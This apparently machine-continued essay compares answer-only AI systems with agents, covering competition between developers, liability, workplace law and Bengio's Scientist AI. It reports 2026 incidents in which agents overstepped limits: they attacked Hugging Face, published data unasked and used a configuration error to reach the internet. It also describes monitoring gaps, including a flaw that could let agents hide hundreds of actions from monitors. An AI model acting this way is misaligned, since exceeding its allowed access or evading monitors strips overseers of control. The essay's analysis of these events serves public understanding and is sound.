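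In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's own research is done by AI. It uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

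Anthropic's method leaves room for error. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that the company sampled 20% of its work each week in July and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, so Claude helped to measure its own contribution. Supervision may also be light. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors checked all their actions, and one monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review but passed only about 50 to people.

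AI can lead a large share of research work without making research much faster. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old pace, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. For research to go twice as fast, the remaining 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. These figures assume that the index measures shares of working time and that researchers never wait for computers to finish an experiment.

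Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. One likely reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that Claude was writing so much of the code that human review became the constraint. Todd, writing from outside the company in May 2026, reached a similar view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he said AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

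Outside evaluators are less sure that the effect is still modest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after seeing extensive private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what that evidence meant.

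Any help that agents give to AI research can also be used to build better oracles. A developer could use thousands of agents to run the experiments behind a better predictor, then sell a product that only answers questions. Branwen lists this among the problems with tool AI, because building a good enough tool might require another AI that is dangerous. A developer that wanted to avoid agents altogether would also have to keep them out of its own laboratory and have people run every experiment its models suggested.

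## Competition between developers and the limits of restraint

A developer that kept agents out of its own laboratory would work more slowly than one that used them. In 2008, a commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness*, apparently named Tim Tyler, warned about rivals whose AI didn't wait for people. He made a similar objection to oracles in general, arguing that an AI that only advises can do less for its owner because advice is a weak way of affecting the world. He thought the owner would probably be overrun by "a huge army of robots" built by somebody with a different strategy.

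One reader replied that if AI researchers could cooperate, they could agree to build only oracles. Another doubted that anyone yet knew who would have to cooperate. A third objected that an oracle wouldn't care about the robots. But if its owner asked how to avoid defeat, even an oracle that didn't care might honestly answer that the only way was to run the code for an agent at once. One reader concluded that an AI's safety would make it dangerous, because its owner would lose to somebody "meaner or dumber".

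Academic work on oracles mostly left out this problem. A critic later complained that papers on confining AI, including *Thinking inside the box*, had addressed whether people could contain an oracle but not whether containing it would be enough. A defender answered that the serious researchers had always known it wouldn't be. The defender said they hoped one careful group would have the only oracle for some months and use it to gain a decisive lead, but avoided writing this down because it sounded like asking to be trusted to run the world. The plan requires one group to be well ahead of everyone else, and no developer has clearly had such a lead in recent years.

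### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to build answer-only systems or agents. The numbers below are illustrative profits, with A's listed first.

| | B builds answer-only systems | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A builds answer-only systems | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds agents | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B builds answer-only systems, A earns 4 by building agents and 3 by not building them. If B builds agents, A earns 2 by building them and 1 by not building them. A therefore earns more with agents whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so building agents is the dominant strategy for both. Each ends up with 2, although each would have earned 3 if neither had built agents. This can happen even if neither is reckless, and a promise to hold back doesn't prevent it because each would gain by breaking the promise.

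Now suppose each agent builder has to pay 2 for the harm its agents do to other people.

| | B builds answer-only systems | B builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| A builds answer-only systems | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A builds agents | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Building answer-only systems is now the dominant strategy, since it earns a developer 3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0, depending on what its rival builds. Any charge above 1 on agents would have this effect, because before the charge agents earn exactly 1 more than answer-only systems whatever the rival does.

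The charge has to be reliable. If courts make developers pay for only half the harm, the expected charge is 1, which exactly cancels the gain from building agents. The charge also has to apply to both developers. If A's country imposes it and B's country doesn't, A builds answer-only systems and earns 1, while B builds agents and earns 4.

Developers who face the same choice repeatedly might hold back without any charge. Suppose each of two developers builds answer-only systems until the other builds an agent, and then builds agents permanently. The first to build an agent gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so neither gains overall by going first if it expects at least one more round on average. But this works only if each can quickly see what the other is doing, and if one round's advantage isn't enough to win outright.

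The tables also leave out customers. Competition often lowers companies' profits while making their customers better off, and customers might gain a lot from agents that save them time. The case for holding agents back therefore depends on how much harm they do, not on the fall in developers' profits from 3 to 2.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the first table. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the new policy no longer committed it to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A developer can pause and still be ahead afterwards if it has a long lead, but without a lead it loses business to rivals that continue.

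That summer, developers got a reason to slow down that had little to do with rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI later described tests by outside evaluators in which agents also reached the open internet. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given them access in one case, and in another a security company had misconfigured a test it meant to isolate.

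In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents gathering information from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. In one case, the agents published official data without being asked, though the data was already public, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, a Russian summary of NBC News reporting.

A model without tools could not have done any of this by itself, so the incidents support the old claim that answer-only systems are safer in at least this respect. The badly configured test also shows that the people who build a box can leave it open by mistake. This is a more mundane failure than the one the Oxford researchers had worried about, in which an oracle talks its keepers into opening the box.

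OpenAI first responded by restricting what its models could do. On 18 August 2026, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For a short time, the work that continued there was close to answer-only, but OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run ten days after the announcement, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

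A second pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found.

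The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

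OpenAI chose to monitor its agents more closely instead of having people approve their actions. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could do a lot in that hour, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds only about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That is probably far less than the cost of having a person check each step, so it is easy to see why a company under competitive pressure would prefer monitoring.

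### Anthropic's six weeks

No particular incident prompted Anthropic to hold back. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei, its chief executive, called this "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay now means giving up more progress than it did then.

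UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the pause, which made up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it released new versions of two models in November. However, the blogger believes that the company did move something, because it had already mentioned the delay in its October filing for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That risk gives rivals much more reason to trust the claim than a blog post alone would, which is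 a small example of how law can make restraint believable.

It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. An earlier delay seems to have hurt the company more. Amodei wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

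These decisions show that a developer can pause some of its work for weeks without a law or an agreement with its rivals, which the simple game would not predict. But the pauses were short compared with the leads at stake, and OpenAI resumed training agents after each one. Neither company proposed replacing agents with systems that only answer questions.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) described the problem in much the same terms as the game. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories included senior staff, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines.

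Their employers soon took a similar position. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period on 12 September. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the four could in theory have slowed down at any time, and named competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to slowing down together.

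The proposals had become more specific by 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that Amodei suggested a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

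Anthropic has meanwhile imposed a shorter wait on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is roughly what one would expect from the game, because a developer that loses business by waiting alone will accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

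A developer could also want such a law for selfish reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that make small custom models could not. This is a reasonable objection to requiring the same audits of everyone, but it is weaker against a waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models, because few small companies train those.

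Agreements on restraint are also hard to enforce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes mandatory risk reports but doubts they would be hard to game. He also says developers have not given embedded evaluators, the outside experts who work inside a company, all the access they promised. If rivals can't quickly detect a broken agreement, they can't respond in time to deter violations.

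Governments had done little to change the incentives by early December. Developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Trump considered the fears exaggerated and planned no limits of his own, saying the US would keep its lead over China. He did agree with President Xi to exchange information about AI risks and coordinate on safety.

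Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. How much the pact would restrict agents depends on the meaning of control. If people must approve each consequential step, the pact would rule out most of what makes agents attractive to buyers. If people only need to be able to switch a system off, developers could keep building agents much as they do now.

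### Whether law could change the outcome

On one reading of this history, competition makes agents almost inevitable, because a developer or country that holds back alone loses ground. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require international agreement. He wants the US to pause AI research first and try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

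Competition may not be the whole explanation. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on having rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone took part. A developer that would still refuse would presumably build agents even if it had no competitors, and an agreement among rivals would remove only one of its reasons for building them.

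On the other reading, people set the payoffs and can change them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Airlines compete hard on price, but safety rules apply to all of them, so none can undercut the rest by skipping inspections.

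Liability could work similarly by making developers pay for harm. Amodei wants to keep existing tort law, under which people can sue those who injure them, and says obeying an AI statute should not shield a company from such claims. But he would hold developers liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. He and Mowshowitz both think liability isn't enough without regulation.

This form of liability wouldn't produce the second table. If reasonable care lowers an agent builder's payoff by 0.5, and a careful builder owes nothing for the harm that still occurs, building agents earns 3.5 against an answer-only rival and 1.5 against another careful agent builder. Building an answer-only system earns 3 and 1 against the same rivals. Agents remain the dominant choice, so the law would make developers build them more carefully, which may be what Amodei wants, but it would not bring back oracles.

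A law could favour answer-only systems by making developers strictly liable for their agents, so that they pay for all the harm the agents cause, however careful the developers were. But a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages would be weakest for the disasters that worry safety researchers most. A law could also require a person to approve certain actions, as some laws already do in particular fields. Competition makes agents likely under current rules, but different rules might change that. The harder problem is getting rival countries to adopt them.

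### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, proposed a limit that would allow many agents. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They rank systems by how much of a program's course the model decides:

1. The program simply displays the model's output.
2. The model chooses which of two paths the program takes.
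3. The model chooses a tool and what to put into it.
4. The model decides whether to carry on and what to do next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues would stop before the fifth level, where a system writes its own code. They argue that at the first four levels, developers control which code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A system that writes its own code could create security problems its developers never foresaw.

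They reached this view by collecting claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then considering how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that giving agents more control increases the risks to people, and that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". They also cited a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

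Mitchell and colleagues discuss some opposing views. Supporters of full autonomy say it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or offset human errors and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous by nature, and hope it will help solve problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any such system. This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't address what a developer should do if a rival gives up that control and gains from it.

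Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit also seems too strong. They acknowledge that assistance and efficiency can improve as autonomy increases, at least when the system is accurate. Because they sorted arguments without measuring the size of the benefits and harms, their review makes a stronger case for caution than for a ban.

They note that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. This suggests that developers will hold back without a ban when the harm would fall on paying customers, who can demand a refund or leave. A stranger whose website an agent disrupts has much less influence over the developer, so restraint is less likely in that case unless the law requires it.

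The proposed limit is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues' ranking puts any system that writes and runs new code at the fifth level, which would include Claude Code and Codex. Elsewhere, they define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent would be acceptable as long as its workspace stayed sealed, but the seal on OpenAI's workspace failed in September.

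## Where answer-only systems remain in use

Most people who use a chatbot still get an answer from it and then act on the answer themselves. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which has the data but also an interest in the results. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 1.1 million messages sent from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025 into three categories. A language model labelled the messages, so no researcher read them. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, such as how to create a budget. "Doing" meant requesting output, such as a rewritten email or a computer program. "Expressing" covered messages that did neither, such as small talk.

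Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing had equal shares in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had reached 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%. The number of doing messages still more than quadrupled, because total traffic grew from 451 million messages a day to about 2.6 billion in roughly the same year.

The "doing" category doesn't measure agency. Someone who asks for a polite email to a landlord receives a draft and still has to send it, which makes ChatGPT answer-only under the definitions used here. An "asking" message can make the software do more, since a question about train strikes may set off several web searches. At work, 56% of messages were "doing," but most of those were writing tasks, so the figure mainly reflects people delegating drafting.

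### What changed by 2026

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This compares two settings, not two points in time as the title suggests. "Asking" is still the largest category outside work, where most of the growth has been. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the work-related share of messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026.

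Xataka's *Creíamos que la IA iba a escribir por nosotros*, a Spanish article on the same data, reports that almost half of work messages are "doing", but it's unclear whether this figure is for Spain or the world. If it holds worldwide, "doing" makes up at most half of work messages and a quarter of the rest, or about a third of all messages (0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.25), which is no more than in mid-2025.

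The topics also suggest that people mostly want advice and information. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, practical guidance accounted for 28.1% of messages in September 2026, writing for 21.4% and seeking information for 20.2%. These shares are approximate. OpenAI's newer series puts seeking information at 18.3% in June 2025, while Chatterji and colleagues put it at 24% by the middle of that year, using the same classifier instructions on a different sample. According to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026), making decisions and solving problems was the largest category of Americans' work requests in early 2026, at 21.6%. Requests for help with giving advice had grown from 5.5% to 9% in a year.

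Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 13.5% of messages to 4.6%, which is probably evidence of a shift towards agents. Chatterji and colleagues had already suggested that programmers were moving to other tools, including coding agents. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes both Codex and company accounts, so when a programmer stops pasting code into ChatGPT and gives the job to Codex, that work disappears from the figures. The data are a good record of personal use of the chat window, but they omit the places where agents are most common.

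### Few users and a great deal of text

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 among people who had used either product in the previous 28 days.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text produced |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
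| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Among people with personal accounts, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as much text in Codex as the average person did in ChatGPT. Whether agents have overtaken chatbots therefore depends on whether one counts people or text. Counting text favours agents, because much of what they write is code and commands that nobody reads. But a count of people gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe a month as to someone who runs agents all day.

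The two products also overlap. In the week before 11 June, 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges and 60.3% of Codex exchanges used at least one external tool. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, since a chatbot may use a tool just to look something up. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so the low figure for personal accounts may not last, but most people with personal accounts were still using only a chatbot.

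### Protein structures and weather

Some of the most successful AI systems in science are closer to the original idea of an oracle than any chatbot. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape of a protein. It takes the protein's sequence of amino acids, together with similar sequences from other organisms, and returns a position in space for each atom and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. A biologist might ignore the regions with low scores, use the rest of the predicted shape to decide where a drug could attach, and then test the idea in a laboratory. A public database now holds more than 200 million of these predictions.

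Weather models work in a similar way. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put a model called AIFS into regular operation in February 2025, alongside its older model based on physics. AIFS takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, including temperature, wind and humidity at many heights, and predicts the state six hours from now:

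x(t + 6) = f(x(t), x(t − 6)).

An AI weather model can produce a ten-day forecast by predicting six hours ahead 40 times, using each prediction as input for the next. A forecaster at a national weather service compares the result with other models' forecasts and decides whether to issue a storm warning, and local officials decide whether to evacuate people.

Neither system needs a counterfactual oracle's safeguards, because its predictions can't alter the weather or how a protein folds. A forecast of a bank run can affect the outcome because depositors read it. Both systems also learned mainly from fixed records, so their training didn't reward them for influencing anybody. They can still mislead people through ordinary errors. The first version of AIFS learned by minimising squared error, which favours averages. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the forecast with the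 lowest expected error shows a weaker storm over both. In July 2025, the centre added a version that produces many different forecasts and was trained with a score that doesn't reward this blurring.

Agents have begun to use such predictors as components. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues described language-model agents that planned how to design small antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents' plan combined a version of AlphaFold with two other programs and produced 92 designs. People then tested the designs in a laboratory and found two that bound better to recent variants of the virus. *Zephyrus* (2025), a paper on weather science, gave a language model similar access to weather data and forecasting models through code.

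In these arrangements the predictor is still answer-only, but a program now decides what to ask it and what to do with the reply. This resembles Drexler's picture of many bounded services working together. It also means that heavy use of a predictor is no longer good evidence that people are making the decisions. (A predictor can also be put to the opposite use, as a check on an agent's proposed actions.)

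### When the last step costs little

Answer-only systems seem to last where the step left to the person is quick or where a mistake would be serious. Suppose a chatbot drafts an email that would have taken ten minutes to write. The user spends 30 seconds reading it and two seconds sending it, so a system that also sent the email would save very little time. A programmer who had to copy 40 commands from a chat window, at 30 seconds each, would lose 20 minutes. An agent would help the programmer far more, even if both people trust the model equally.

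Answer-only systems don't always do best where answers are easy to check, although Bostrom's argument about oracles might suggest that they do. Johnston and colleagues call software "comparatively easy to verify", yet software work makes up the largest share of what people ask Codex, an agent, to do. Easy checking helps an oracle when a person does the checking, because the person can reject a bad answer before anything happens. If a program can check the work, an agent can run the test, correct its own mistake and continue. A weather forecast is easy to check only after the storm, which is too late for officials deciding whether to evacuate.

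High stakes favour answer-only systems more consistently, because having a person check an answer is a small burden compared with the harm of an unnecessary evacuation or a mistaken operation. A company has less reason to keep that check if it can leave others to bear the consequences of its mistakes, which is one reason for governments to require it.

### Decisions that the law reserves for people

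On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, but employers may still use AI in these decisions. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the main duties take effect on 1 July 2027 and apply when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. A person must then corroborate the system's output, using either the information behind it or other evidence, such as witness interviews. The employer can't use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system.

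Suppose a delivery company's software recommends firing a driver for 14 late deliveries. A manager who talks to the driver may learn that roadworks had closed half the route, and the company then can't use the recommendation. But a manager who opens the delivery log and counts 14 late deliveries has also checked the output against the information behind it. The law seems to allow either kind of review, although only the first is likely to catch the mistake. An employer could also claim that the software was just one factor among several, and then these duties might not apply.

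Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, objecting to what he called "unfocused notification requirements", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. That version would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote both bills, said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. Newsom also approved a rule prohibiting lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI. Another new law, described in PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

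These laws restrict agents less than they seem to. An agent could still collect the driver's records, email his colleagues for statements and draft the dismissal letter. The employment law requires a person only for the final decision, so a company can automate nearly everything before it.

The European Union's AI Act covers more decisions but requires looser control. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge borrowers. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. Two people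 must usually confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

Companies were due to start complying with most of these duties in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, older EU data protection law gives people some protection against significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

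### Whether the person really decides

Under EU law, a system that only answers questions can count as making the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

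Experiments suggest that people often follow bad advice even when they are free to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

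The doctors who saw only sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who saw some bad advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the unadjusted gap on those cases was about 23 points. The second group must still have rejected or corrected some of the bad advice, or their scores on those cases would have been much lower. With 44 doctors and no group working without AI, the trial can't establish whether bad advice was worse than none.

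In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 management consultants and gave some of them a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to using it. The consultants were skilled and working in their own field, and the introduction evidently didn't protect them from GPT-4's mistakes.

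People can also make the opposite mistake and underuse a system's answers. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases, with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In that test, leaving the decision to the doctors lost most of what GPT-4 could have contributed. Written cases favor GPT-4 because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Still, the result weakens any general claim that having a human make the decision improves the outcome.

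Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations from software when it made them think first, for example by asking for their answer before showing its own. Participants tended to like these designs least. A reviewer under California's law could likewise examine the driver's record before seeing the software's recommendation. But this takes almost as long as deciding without the software, and employers buy such software largely to save that time.

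## Scientist AI, a current attempt to build a predictor without goals

AlphaFold and the weather models each predict one kind of thing. Bengio wants to build a predictor that can answer questions about almost anything but has no goals of its own. That would be much closer to the original idea of an oracle.

In February 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argued that nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals that reliably prevent unwanted behaviour, and that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain power. Their alternative separates understanding the world from acting on it. One part of the system generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggested using it to help scientists, check the actions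 that agents propose, and help people build even smarter AI more safely.

They also claimed that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. An agent with more computation may instead get better at finding loopholes in its instructions.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it raised US$30 million at launch and had more than US$35 million by late August. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated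 computing in Canada. The research team still seems small. Ten of the 16 people who wrote the project's main technical paper work at LawZero.

### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) traces hidden goals in current models to two sources. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. The first stage of the new design deals with imitation.

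Before training, software would turn every document into two kinds of records. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a source claimed and when. For example, the software would turn the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards into a true record by putting "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" in front of it.

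The predictor then has to estimate whether each claim is true. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working before anyone reports on it. Its manufacturer would claim success 95% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the manufacturer's claim raises the probability to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28.

An independent laboratory then also reports success. If it would report success for 90% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones, the probability that the drug works rises to 0.88. A model that learned only to continue text might repeat the manufacturer's claim because many documents contain it. Scientist AI would treat the claim as weak evidence, since the manufacturer's wish to sell the drug partly explains it.

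The probability of a statement after taking account of all the evidence is its Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues write it as

Pₙ(·) = P₀(·| Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the fixed set of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any records. The prior favours simple accounts of how the world works. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network, the predictor, learns to approximate it. The penalty in training is zero only if the predictor's answers match the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that it reports what the evidence supports without regard to the effects. It can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

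Bengio and colleagues have written requirements for the software that would sort the records, but not the software itself. A harder problem is that most records outside science would be communication acts, so the predictor might rarely practise judging plain facts. They propose that whenever someone claims x, training must include "x is true" as one possible explanation of the claim. This forces the predictor to estimate the truth of claims in every subject. But "x is true" could come to mean something like "most sources say x". They expect that meaning to fit badly with measurements and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and they want to test this. The two meanings differ mainly where most sources are wrong, and a superhuman adviser would be most useful in those same cases.

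### Proposing explanations and withholding answers

A second network, the explainer, proposes hypotheses that bear on a question. The predictor estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it. If the question is whether the drug will pass its next trial, the explainer might propose that the drug binds to a certain protein. Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 0.7, and gives the drug a 0.6 chance of passing if it binds and 0.05 if it doesn't. The drug's overall chance of passing is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.44. A scientist who doubts the answer can see which hypothesis it depends on. In practice, the system would sample several sets of hypotheses and average the results.

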